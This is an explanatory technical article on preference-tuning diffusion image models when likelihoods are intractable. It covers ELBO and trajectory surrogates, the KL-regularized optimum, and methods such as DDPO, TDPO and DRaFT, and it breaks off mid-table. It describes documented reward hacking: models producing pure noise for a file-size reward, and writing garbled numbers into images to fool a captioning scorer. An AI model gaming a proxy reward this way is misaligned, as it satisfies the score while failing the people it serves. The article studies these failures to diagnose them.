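# Reward hacking when preference-tuning diffusion models whose likelihoods are intractable

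## Diffusion models, the missing likelihood and the preference-tuning objective

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, or sometimes text, over many small denoising steps. Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models dominate high-fidelity image generation. Developers first train them on huge collections of captioned pictures from the internet, and the models pick up the collections' faults. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) mentions unsafe images, images that do not match the prompt and undesirable styles among these faults.

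Preference tuning is a second round of training that aims to correct faults in an image generator's output. People compare pairs of images, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the generator so that its images score well with that network. The score is a proxy reward, an automatic stand-in for human judgment. Reward hacking occurs when the generator learns to raise the score in ways that people dislike.

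Many preference-tuning methods come from work on language models. Their formulas contain the likelihood of an output, which is the probability (for images, the probability density) that the model assigns to the finished output. A language model provides this number with almost no extra computation, but a diffusion model does not, so practitioners replace it with a quantity they can compute, called a likelihood surrogate. When tuning goes wrong, the cause may be the reward, the optimization itself or the surrogate, and people can rarely tell which from the images alone. Separating these causes requires some knowledge of how the sampler works and what the tuning objective favors.

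### Training and sampling

Training relies on a fixed procedure for corrupting images, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe in detail. The procedure mixes a training image x₀ with Gaussian noise in n small steps, until almost nothing of the image remains in xₙ. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, a single formula leads straight to any step t:

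xₜ = aₜ x₀ + sₜ ε

Here ε is noise from a standard normal distribution, aₜ shrinks from near 1 to near 0 as t grows, and sₜ = √(1 − aₜ²). The network takes the noisy image xₜ, the step number and usually a prompt, and outputs an estimate ε̂(xₜ, t) of the noise. Training minimizes the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖², averaged over images, steps and noise samples. This is ordinary regression, which is why diffusion models scale so well, according to *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026).

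Sampling runs the other way. It starts from pure noise xₙ, and at each step the sampler removes part of the predicted noise and then adds a little fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = mₜ(xₜ) + σₜ z, where mₜ(xₜ) = (1/cₜ) · [xₜ − ((1 − cₜ²)/sₜ) · ε̂(xₜ, t)]

The symbol z stands for the fresh standard Gaussian noise, σₜ for its preset size, and cₜ = aₜ/aₜ₋₁ for the factor by which one corruption step shrinks the image. Given xₜ, the next image therefore follows a Gaussian distribution with a known center and a known width:

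p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = N(mₜ(xₜ), σₜ² I)

The log-density of a single denoising step is −‖xₜ₋₁ − mₜ(xₜ)‖² / (2σₜ²) plus a constant, so computing it takes one evaluation of the network.

Each denoising step has to be small. Many clean images are compatible with one very noisy image, and the best regression prediction is their average, which looks blurry. Early steps fix the overall layout and later ones fill in detail. A Gaussian also describes the true reverse step well only when that step removes little noise. For this reason, early diffusion models typically took 1,000 steps in sequence.

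An SDE sampler solves a stochastic differential equation, adding fresh noise at each step. An ODE sampler solves an ordinary differential equation without adding fresh noise, so the starting noise fully determines the result. With a perfectly trained network, both samplers produce the same distribution of images at every noise level. ODE samplers need far fewer steps. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses as few as 10 in its experiments.

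### Why a finished image has no cheap likelihood

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole text, or its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a likelihood of 0.01. The network can compute all the token probabilities in one pass over the finished text, and there is only one way to generate that sequence of tokens, from left to right.

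A diffusion model has a known probability for each step too, but countless routes end in the same image. Different starting noise, followed by different fresh noise along the way, can arrive at an identical picture. The likelihood has to add up all of them:

p(x₀) = ∫ p(xₙ) p(xₙ₋₁ | xₙ) ⋯ p(x₀ | x₁) dx₁ ⋯ dxₙ

For a model that works directly on the pixels of a 512-by-512 color image, each intermediate state holds 786,432 numbers, so 1,000 steps give an integral over about 786 million dimensions. The integral has no closed form because the neural network appears in every factor. Averaging over randomly drawn paths does not help either, because almost none of them pass near the image in question.

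The ODE sampler offers a way out in principle. Without fresh noise, each image corresponds to exactly one starting noise, and the sum over routes disappears. One can follow the image back to its noise, look up the density of that noise, and correct for how much the flow stretched or squeezed space on the way:

log p(x₀) = log p(xₙ) + ∫ div v dt

Here v is the velocity of the flow from image to noise, and its divergence, div v, measures how fast neighboring points spread apart. The calculation is exact apart from numerical error, but it gives the likelihood under the ODE sampler. An SDE sampler with an imperfect network draws from a somewhat different distribution.

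Training on these likelihoods would take a great deal of computation. Each one requires solving the equation in full, with the divergence computed at every step, and training would then have to differentiate the result with respect to the network's weights, for every image in every update. *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies* (2025) describes the divergence estimates as computationally prohibitive. *Fine-Tuning Flow Matching via Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Reconstructions* (2025) does simulate the equation repeatedly, but finds the approach most effective where the outputs have relatively few dimensions, which is not the case for images.

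### Two substitutes for the likelihood

The evidence lower bound, or ELBO, replaces the integral with a quantity that can never exceed the log-likelihood. Let q be the distribution of noisy versions x₁, …, xₙ that the corruption procedure makes from x₀. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by q turns the integral into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), which gives

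log p(x₀) = log E_q[p(x₀, …, xₙ) / q(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀)] ≥ E_q[log p(x₀, …, xₙ) − log q(x₁, …, xₙ | x₀)]

The right-hand side is the ELBO. It splits into one term per step, and each term compares the model's denoising step with the step that would be correct if x₀ were known. Both are Gaussians of the same width, so the comparison comes down to the squared distance between their centers, and that distance is proportional to the error in the predicted noise. Apart from terms for the two ends of the chain,

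ELBO(x₀) = −Σₜ wₜ E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖² + constant

with weights wₜ that follow from the noise schedule. To estimate it, one adds noise to a finished image at a randomly chosen level and measures how badly the network predicts that noise. The path that produced the image plays no part, so any sampler will do, and there is no need to store intermediate states.

The gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood differs from image to image and changes as the model changes. A rise in the ELBO during tuning can therefore mean that the image has become more likely or only that the gap has narrowed. Choi and colleagues approximate the gap as a constant that does not matter for training. Practitioners also alter the ELBO's weights. Setting them all to 1 is common, and Choi and colleagues test a variant that rescales the error by its own size. With altered weights, the result need not be a lower bound,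 although researchers still call it an ELBO.

The trajectory likelihood stays with the one path that the sampler actually took and multiplies the Gaussian probabilities along it:

log p(path) = Σₜ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

This number is exact, but it describes the path rather than the image, so two paths to the same image can have very different values. Training with it requires an SDE sampler, because an ODE step has zero variance and its Gaussian density degenerates. It also requires a record of the whole path. Choi and colleagues consider the resulting memory and compute use its main practical drawbacks.

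### The objective and its optimum

The proxy reward usually comes from a reward model. For images, developers often start from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a caption, and train it further on human choices. The dataset for HPSv2, a widely used reward model, contains 798,000 choices over 434,000 images. For each choice, one annotator picks the better of two images that different generators made from the same prompt. Jena and colleagues report that most reward models of this kind predict unseen choices with at most 65 to 70% accuracy. Human disagreement probably explains part of the shortfall. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two studies of text in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

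Given a reward r(x), the standard objective is to choose the model p that maximizes

E[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's own outputs. The second is the KL penalty, which increases as the model moves away from p_ref, the reference model before tuning. KL(p ‖ p_ref) is the average of log p(x) − log p_ref(x) over outputs x drawn from p, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

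The best possible p has a simple form. Writing out the KL term and collecting the logarithms gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states for this objective in general:

E[r(x)] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref) = β log Z − β KL(p ‖ p_opt), where p_opt(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the unique optimum is p_opt, the reference model with each output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

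A toy example with three possible images shows the effect of β. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 2 and 3.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 2.35 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.76 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | under 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 3.00 |

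At β = 1, a model that produced only the third image would get a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 1.39. The unchanged reference model scores higher, at 1.70, and the optimum scores 2.03. At β = 0.1, the penalty for the same one-image model is only 0.16, and its total is almost equal to the optimum for that β.

In practice nobody can compute p_opt by listing all images, so training approaches it through samples. Policy gradient methods, which come from reinforcement learning, rest on the identity

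∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) ∇log p(x)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The procedure draws outputs, scores them, and shifts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. Most versions first subtract the average reward of a group of outputs for the same prompt, so that below-average outputs become less probable. To get several updates out of one batch, they also weight each sample by the policy ratio, p(x)/p_old(x), the probability of the sample under the current model divided by its probability under the model that produced it.

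Both log p(x) and the policy ratio require the likelihood. According to Choi and colleagues, these methods need likelihoods that are exact and efficient to compute, which diffusion models do not provide. Errors matter most in the ratio, because it exponentiates the change in log-likelihood. A surrogate that overstates this change by 0.5 inflates the ratio by 65%.

In the simplest policy gradient, replacing the image likelihood log p(x) with the trajectory likelihood log p(path) makes the update noisier but introduces no bias. The reward depends only on the finished image, and the average of ∇log p(path) over all paths to an image is exactly ∇log p(x) for that image. This guarantee does not extend to practical methods that also cap the policy ratio and add a KL penalty, because both can take different values for a path than for the image at its end.

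Other methods don't need the likelihood. If the reward model is differentiable, developers can send the reward's gradient back through the sampler to update the generator's weights. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* also cites methods from control theory that target the KL-regularized objective exactly, although current versions must carry reward gradients back through the whole sampling process.

### Collapse at the optimum

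In the toy case, variety disappears as β shrinks, even though every probability is exact. Jena and colleagues prove the limiting case, with no penalty, in their Lemma 1. Suppose a model can take any distribution and maximizes the expected reward. Moving probability from a lower-scoring image to a top-scoring one always raises the expected reward, so the best distribution places all probability on the top-scoring image, or on some mixture of images if several tie. The proof makes no assumption about the training algorithm or the nature of the reward. It also covers attempts to weaken the reward by randomly switching off parts of the reward model, because the average over those random versions is another reward with its own maximum.

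Jena and colleagues use the lemma to argue that such collapse does not reveal a defect in particular rewards. Korbak and colleagues had made the same argument for language models. They argued that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, maximizing it would leave a model that generates only the single best text. They concede that a user may want just the best answer for tasks such as translation, but argue that a full distribution is still useful there, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The concession matters less for image generation, since people commonly ask for several images per prompt and choose among them.

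The KL penalty can give negligible protection against collapse, though how much it gives is disputed. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that for a finite set of outputs and any β above zero, the optimum keeps some probability on every output the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be tiny. The formula for p_opt implies that a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward image over the other by e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. In the toy case at β = 0.1, the first image keeps a probability of roughly five in a billion.

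GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the problem lies in the target distribution itself, which tends to concentrate its mass under common settings such as a small β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but needs careful tuning to do so.

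A real network may also be unable to represent p_opt. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. As β shrinks, the ideal target becomes the reference model restricted to valid outputs, which preserves all their variety. If the network cannot reach that target, training favors models that stay close to the reference and produce more valid outputs, with the second factor weighted by 1/β. For small β, a narrow model with a slightly higher share of valid outputs therefore beats a varied one. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction of how a model could collapse even with no error in the likelihood.

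### Three failures and a test

Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" for this loss of variety. The term more often refers to a conflict between the proxy reward and what it was meant to capture, and either problem can occur without the other. A gold score, which is a separate measure of quality from people or from scorers not used in training, reveals this conflict. Reward hacking, or reward over-optimization, then means that the proxy reward rises while the gold score falls. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens when a reward model learns from a fixed dataset. Tuning pushes the generator toward outputs unlike any in that dataset, and the reward model can score these outputs highly even when their quality is low.

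Suppose people would give the three toy images gold scores of 1, 2 and 0, so the proxy reward is wrong about the third. As β falls from 1 to 0.1, the optimum's average proxy reward rises from 2.35 to 3.00. The average gold score is 1.10 for the reference model, but 0.76 for the optimum at β = 1 and almost 0 at β = 0.1. Reward hacking therefore occurs here even though the likelihoods are exact and the optimization is perfect.

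Diversity collapse, also called mode collapse, occurs when the outputs for one prompt become nearly alike. If people agree with the original rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the optimum at β = 0.1 shows diversity collapse but not reward hacking, because the gold score rises along with the proxy.

In training collapse, the proxy reward falls or training diverges, so the generator is not exploiting anything. Exact optimization cannot produce this result. The reference model has zero penalty, and the optimum scores at least as well on the full objective, so the optimum's average reward can never be lower than the reference model's. Training collapse therefore always results from how the objective was optimized. The likelihood surrogate is one possible cause, but an excessive learning rate could do the same damage to a language model with exact likelihoods.

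It is therefore useful to ask whether each reported failure would have occurred with an exact likelihood and the same reward. If so, the failure is not distinctive of diffusion models, and a better surrogate will not fix it. This test rests on a distinction Korbak and colleagues draw between choosing a target distribution and approximating it, each of which can fail in its own way. The reward, the reference model and β determine the target, and a surrogate normally affects only the approximation. The exception is a surrogate inside the KL penalty, which also changes the target.

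Nobody can run this test directly on a large image diffusion model, because its exact likelihood is unavailable. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes partly from proofs about p_opt and partly from image generators that work token by token and so have exact likelihoods. The closest thing to a controlled experiment is to swap one surrogate for another while keeping the reward the same.

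## DDPO on Stable Diffusion: early documented reward exploits

In an early comparison, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used two methods to tune Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model. Reward-weighted regression uses the denoising loss in place of a log-likelihood, while denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) uses the exact probability of each denoising step. The paper's appendix shows two ways tuned models earned high rewards with useless images. Both are among the earliest documented cases of reward hacking in this family of methods.

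### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression changes ordinary diffusion training very little. The current model generates 10,000 images, a reward function scores them, and the model then trains on its own images with the usual denoising loss. The only addition is a weight for each image:

w(x₀) = exp(b · r(x₀)) / Z

Here b sets how strongly the weights favor high rewards, and Z normalizes them. Black and colleagues also tried a cruder version that discards the lowest-scoring 90% of images and weights the rest equally.

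This weighting would approximately maximize the reward under a limit on the KL divergence if it used an exact log-likelihood instead of the denoising loss. The denoising loss comes from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the paper calls the procedure "not theoretically justified" for diffusion models. In a blog post about the work, *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, Black (2023) counts two approximations, one in the weighting scheme and one in the loss.

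A perfect network would remove the error in the loss. At each noise level, the weighted loss is a weighted regression, and the best noise prediction for the reweighted distribution of images minimizes it. A sampler with enough small steps would then draw from that distribution, which after one round is p_opt with b in place of 1/β. A real network does not reach the minimum, and short of it, a lower weighted loss does not always mean a higher weighted likelihood.

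### Denoising as a series of decisions

DDPO treats denoising as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and may receive a reward. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image xₜ. The action is the next image, xₜ₋₁, which the sampler draws from the known Gaussian p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ). Only the last step earns a reward, r(x₀), so maximizing the expected total reward is the same as maximizing the expected reward of finished images.

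In each round, the model generates 256 images in 50 steps each and keeps the intermediate states. The reward function scores only the finished images. DDPO then normalizes each score by the running mean and standard deviation for its prompt. Finally, it returns to every stored step and computes the gradient of that step's log-probability. Since xₜ₋₁ = mₜ(xₜ) + σₜ z, the gradient is

∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) = (1/σₜ) z · ∇mₜ(xₜ)

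The fresh noise z pushed the image in some direction. The update moves the center of the Gaussian in that direction if the finished image scored well, and in the opposite direction if it scored badly.

Black and colleagues use two estimators of the overall gradient. The score-function estimator weights the sum of these step gradients by the final reward:

∇E[r(x₀)] = E[r(x₀) Σₜ ∇log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)]

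The score-function estimator needs samples from the current model, so each batch allows only one update. The importance-sampling estimator allows four updates per batch by multiplying each denoising step's term by the policy ratio p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)/p_old(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ).

The score-function gradient is exact on average for the chosen sampler, so DDPO avoids the intractable image likelihood instead of approximating it. The importance-sampling estimator is exact only at the first update, when the current model is the one that produced the batch. After that, an exact correction would need the product of the ratios along the whole path, but DDPO uses each step's ratio alone. Black and colleagues note that the estimator becomes inaccurate as the two models diverge, and they clip the ratios to within 0.0001 of 1, a very narrow range for reinforcement learning. Even if all 50 ratios were 1.0001, their product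 would be only about 1.005.

The guarantee holds only for the chosen sampler, which matters in practice because Stable Diffusion normally samples with guidance, combining a noise prediction made with the prompt and one made without it. In a test with reward-weighted regression, training only the prompted prediction made performance deteriorate rapidly after the first round, so Black and colleagues used the combined prediction in training as well as in sampling. The guarantee also no longer applies if a developer later switches to another sampler.

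DDPO still cannot compute three quantities. The policy ratio for a finished image is the average of the path ratios over all the ways the old model could have reached that image, and training samples only one of them. The entropy of the images for a prompt, which would directly reveal diversity collapse, requires log p(x₀), as does the KL divergence between the tuned model's images and the reference model's. The DDPO experiments had no KL penalty, while DPOK, a concurrent method from another team, adds one computed along the denoising path.

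### Four rewards and a comparison

Two of the rewards were based on JPEG file size. The compressibility task rewarded small files, and the incompressibility task rewarded large ones. All images were 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how well the image compressed. Each prompt named one of 398 animals.

For the aesthetic task, the LAION aesthetics predictor supplied the reward. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's image features, trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The fourth task rewarded images that matched their prompts. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture, and BERTScore measured how close the description was in meaning to the prompt. These prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities, such as "washing dishes".

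DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression on both file-size tasks and the aesthetic task, for the same number of reward evaluations. Black and colleagues plot the reward curves but do not tabulate final scores. The importance-sampling estimator did slightly better than the score-function estimator, probably because it made more updates.

The gap between reward-weighted regression and DDPO reflects more than the likelihood surrogate. Reward-weighted regression trained on batches of 10,000 images and DDPO on batches of 256, so DDPO's data was always fresher. Black and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by varying the batch size for reward-weighted regression. Smaller batches helped up to a point and then hurt, and no setting matched DDPO. The methods still differed in how they used worse images. The regression weights are never negative, so reward-weighted regression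 can only imitate its better images, while DDPO also lowers the probability of the worse ones. The curves track only the reward used in training, so they show that DDPO optimizes that reward more effectively, which can be harmful as well as useful when the reward is flawed.

### The exploits

Under the incompressibility reward, the model first added sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. With further training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained.

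An exact likelihood would not have prevented this. JPEG saves space by exploiting regularities, and noise has almost none, so images of pure noise nearly maximize the reward. Without a KL penalty, even perfect optimization would lead to such images. A penalty could have kept the animals, because the reference model almost never produces pure noise, and p_opt also gives noise a low probability unless β is very small. An exact likelihood would allow an exact penalty, but the developer would still have to include it and choose its strength. The reward measured file size without error but did not require the picture to show an animal.

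The other exploit appeared when prompts asked for a certain number of animals. The model learned to write the number into the picture. In the published example, garbled lettering that reads "sixx ttutttas" appears above eight turtles. The text misled LLaVA about the count, which is known as a typographic attack, and the reward rose even though the number of animals was wrong.

This exploit also comes from a flaw in the reward. A better likelihood would not have changed LLaVA's description of the turtles, and even the exact optimum p_opt gives extra probability to any image that LLaVA overrates. A different training method might have led to this exploit later, or to another one first. Black and colleagues show examples but do not report how often the lettering appeared, so it is hard to judge how common the exploit was.

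Black et al. report that the model eventually destroyed all meaningful content in every task. For the images in the paper, they selected by hand the last checkpoint before each model began to deteriorate.

Black and colleagues trained on four prompts with ImageReward, a reward model built from human preferences, and tracked the aesthetic score separately. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score fell within 25,000 reward evaluations. They considered this over-optimization neither severe nor unusually fast.

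On the prompt-agreement task, nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify a cartoon style. The paper offers two guesses: pictures of animals doing human activities are mostly cartoons in the original training data, or LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily. This change is harder to classify because the first explanation attributes it to the reference model, in which case exact optimization would reproduce it, while the second attributes it to the scorer.

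Another failure came from a faulty aesthetic scorer. In the first version of the paper, training on the aesthetic reward produced elegant black-and-white line drawings. In July 2023 a GitHub user, seashell123 (2023), reported in *reproducing the aesthetic experiment* that a rerun did not produce the drawings and that its scores started at 5.5, whereas the published curve ended at 5.1. Black replied that the original run used Google's TPUs, which had multiplied numbers at reduced precision and distorted the CLIP features. For one test image, the distorted and correct features had a cosine similarity of only 0.8. The faulty scorer gave an ugly meme about the same score as a beautiful painting. Nobody had noticed that DDPO was maximizing a meaningless score because the results looked good enough.

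### Measuring over-optimization with other rewards

The wolf experiment covered four prompts and one pair of scorers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, generalized this idea into a measure they call cross-reward generalization. They train on one reward, score the images with another at intervals, and plot the second score against the first. A falling or slowly rising curve indicates over-optimization. This compares methods at equal training reward, so a method does not look safe merely because it learns slowly.

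The second scorer only approximates human judgment, and its errors may overlap with those of the training reward. In these experiments, the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore (another reward model trained on human choices) all build on versions of CLIP.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that DDPO over-optimizes because it scores only the finished image and ignores everything in between. Their method, TDPO, trains a small additional network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the noisy image at each step. The prediction, V(xₜ), then turns the final reward into a separate value for every step:

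reward at step t = r(x₀) − V(xₜ)

TDPO also updates the generator after every denoising step, for 100 updates per round of sampling, compared with 2 in the baseline version of DDPO. DDPO was also run with 100 updates to separate the effects of the two changes.

With frequent updates, DDPO learned faster but over-optimized more at the same training reward. TDPO learned faster than both versions of DDPO and kept higher scores on rewards it was not trained on. This held for three pairs of training and test rewards, and for eight animals absent from training. At an aesthetic score of about 7, DDPO's pictures had similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for prompts such as "shark" and "fish", while TDPO's were more varied.

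The per-step rewards leave the training objective unchanged. Subtracting V(xₜ) is a standard way to reduce noise in the gradient. It doesn't change the average gradient when the samples come from the current model, because V(xₜ) depends only on the state before the step and the fresh noise z averages to zero. Any protection against over-optimization must therefore come from how training reaches a given reward. The result for DDPO with 100 updates is consistent with this, because only the update schedule and learning rate differed from the baseline. However, more updates per batch also make training rely more on the step-by-step ratios, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from faster optimization.

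The most unexpected finding concerns the critic. A neuron counts as dormant here if its average activation is zero. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had found that dormant neurons waste a network's capacity and that resetting them to random starting weights helps. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for over-optimization:

- Resetting the critic's dormant neurons made over-optimization worse.
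- Resetting all its neurons also made it worse, though by less.
- Resetting only the active neurons, every 10 rounds, reduced it. The resulting method, TDPO-R, also did better than TDPO with a KL penalty.

Neurons that had gone dormant stayed dormant for the rest of training. Zhang and colleagues propose that these neurons limit fitting to the flawed reward, while the active neurons retain patterns learned early in training. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, resting mainly on comparisons of the variants' curves. The mechanism also cannot explain reward hacking in DDPO, which has no critic. When Zhang and colleagues reset active neurons in the generator, it lost what it had learned and struggled to improve.

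Later tests cast doubt on TDPO's advantage over DDPO. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used both methods to train Stable Diffusion v1.5 to an aesthetic score of 7. The DDPO model then had an ImageReward score of 0.97, and the TDPO model had −0.47. When PickScore was the training reward, the ImageReward scores at equal PickScore were 0.99 for DDPO and 0.16 for TDPO. TDPO scored higher in a supplementary comparison with more varied prompts, 0.504 to DDPO's 0.196, although the two models had not reached the same training reward. These are reruns by a team with a competing method and do not settle which method is better, but they show that the ranking can change with the prompts and the setup.

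### Which steps to train

DDPO applies the final reward to every denoising step. Yan and colleagues argue that this wastes effort early on, when the image is still mostly noise, and encourages reward hacking late, when only fine details can change. Their add-on, AdaScope, estimates the finished image at each step. It starts training where the estimate's CLIP score begins to change steadily and stops where the reward levels off. On average, training runs from about step 5 to step 32.

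At an aesthetic score of 7, adding AdaScope to DDPO raised ImageReward from 0.97 to 1.03 and cut training time from 12.3 to 5.2 hours. LPIPS, a measure of how different the images look from one another, rose from 0.581 to 0.672. The benefit was less consistent elsewhere, and adding AdaScope to D3PO, which learns from preferences without a reward model, lowered ImageReward from 0.89 to 0.76.

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, goes further by giving early, middle and late steps different rewards. Early steps earn reward for moving away from the starting noise. Middle steps earn the preference score plus a bonus for exploration, and late steps earn more for staying close to the original model's image. At an aesthetic score of about 6, the method's LPIPS was 0.653, compared with 0.601 for DDPO and 0.646 for the untuned model.

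Yan and colleagues attribute reward hacking to giving every step the same final reward, which they call a compromise, but DDPO's derivation does not support that description. A policy gradient weights each action by all the reward that follows it, and for every denoising step that is exactly r(x₀). Repeating the final reward makes the gradient noisy but does not create a new incentive. The late-stage reward in their method does change the incentive because it works much like a penalty for leaving the reference model, so some of the improvement may come from that penalty rather than from the timing.

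Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a partly different conclusion about timing in *E-GRPO*. They tuned FLUX.1-dev, a newer flow-matching model, with a related policy gradient and 16 sampling steps. Noise added in late steps barely changed the picture, so the reward model scored the results almost the same. They trained on different subsets of steps with HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, as the only reward, and added the CLIP score to the reward in a final run.

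| Steps trained | HPSv2.1 | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 0.311 | 0.388 | 1.089 |
| First 4 | 0.370 | 0.348 | 1.252 |
| First 8 | 0.391 | 0.355 | 1.324 |
| Last 8 | 0.357 | 0.381 | 1.250 |
| All 16 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 1.169 |
| First 8, with CLIP in the reward | 0.382 | 0.401 | 1.494 |

The first 8 steps gave a higher HPSv2.1 score than all 16. Both teams thus find little value in the late steps. They differ on the earliest steps, which AdaScope skips, while Zhang and colleagues got good results from the first 4 alone. The models and samplers differ too much to tell which choice would work elsewhere.

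The CLIP score, which measures prompt agreement, fell below that of the untuned model in all four runs with HPSv2.1 alone, regardless of the choice of steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking. ImageReward rose in the same runs, so whether they show reward hacking depends on which scorer is treated as the gold score. Changing the reward had a clearer effect than changing the steps. When CLIP was added to the reward, the CLIP score recovered, as expected, and ImageReward also rose from 1.324 to 1.494, although neither run had trained on ImageReward.

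## DRaFT: sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

Unlike DDPO, which needs the probability of each denoising step but only the value of the reward, some methods use no probabilities and instead require a differentiable reward. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known of these, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT). Its close relatives are ReFL, from *ImageReward* (2023), and AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). These methods help to separate the causes of failure because they use no likelihood, so a poor likelihood surrogate cannot be the cause when they fail.

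### A gradient without a likelihood

A reward model such as HPSv2 is a neural network, so backpropagation can compute how its score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The sampler is also a long chain of differentiable operations, so backpropagation can continue through it to find how the score depends on the generator's weights.

Let z stand for all the random noise that the sampler uses. Once z is drawn, the finished image x₀ is a fixed function of the weights θ, and

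∇E[r(x₀)] = E[(∂x₀/∂θ)ᵀ ∂r/∂x₀]

The gradient can move inside the average because the distribution of z does not depend on the weights. The method does not use log p(x₀), so it also works with ODE samplers. Clark and colleagues used one with 50 steps.

With an SDE sampler and a smooth reward, this formula and DDPO's score-function estimator both give, on average, the gradient of the same objective, so the optimum is also the same. The estimates differ in noise because DDPO uses only a single reward value per image, while DRaFT uses the reward's derivative with respect to every pixel. On the LAION aesthetic score, Clark and colleagues found their most efficient variants more than 200 times faster than DDPO.

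DRaFT requires a differentiable reward, which rules out some useful ones. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) gives as examples rule-based checks for objects and legible text. Clark and colleagues had to rewrite JPEG compression in differentiable form before they could use it.

Memory is the other obstacle, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion with 50 steps would need about 1 terabyte. Two standard techniques reduce this. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction BA, so the layer uses W + BA. This cuts the number of trained weights from 800 million to 800,000 and halves the memory. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed, which brings the total down to about 15 gigabytes.

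### Truncation to the last K steps

All the denoising steps share the same weights, so each step contributes a term to the gradient:

∂x₀/∂θ = Σₜ (∂x₀/∂xₜ₋₁) (∂xₜ₋₁/∂θ)

On the right, the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights on that one step. DRaFT-K still runs the whole sampler but keeps only the gradient terms from the last K steps. ReFL stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump and backpropagates through that prediction alone. AlignProp draws K at random between 0 and 50. DRaFT-LV uses K = 1, but also makes two slightly noised copies of the finished image and sums the gradients from denoising them, which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate.

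Truncation costs accuracy, because the shortened sum is no longer the gradient of the expected reward. It nevertheless produced higher rewards. Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates and measured the same reward on test prompts:

| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT, last 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT, last 10 | 0.3431 |
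| DRaFT, last 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT, last 1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.3536 |

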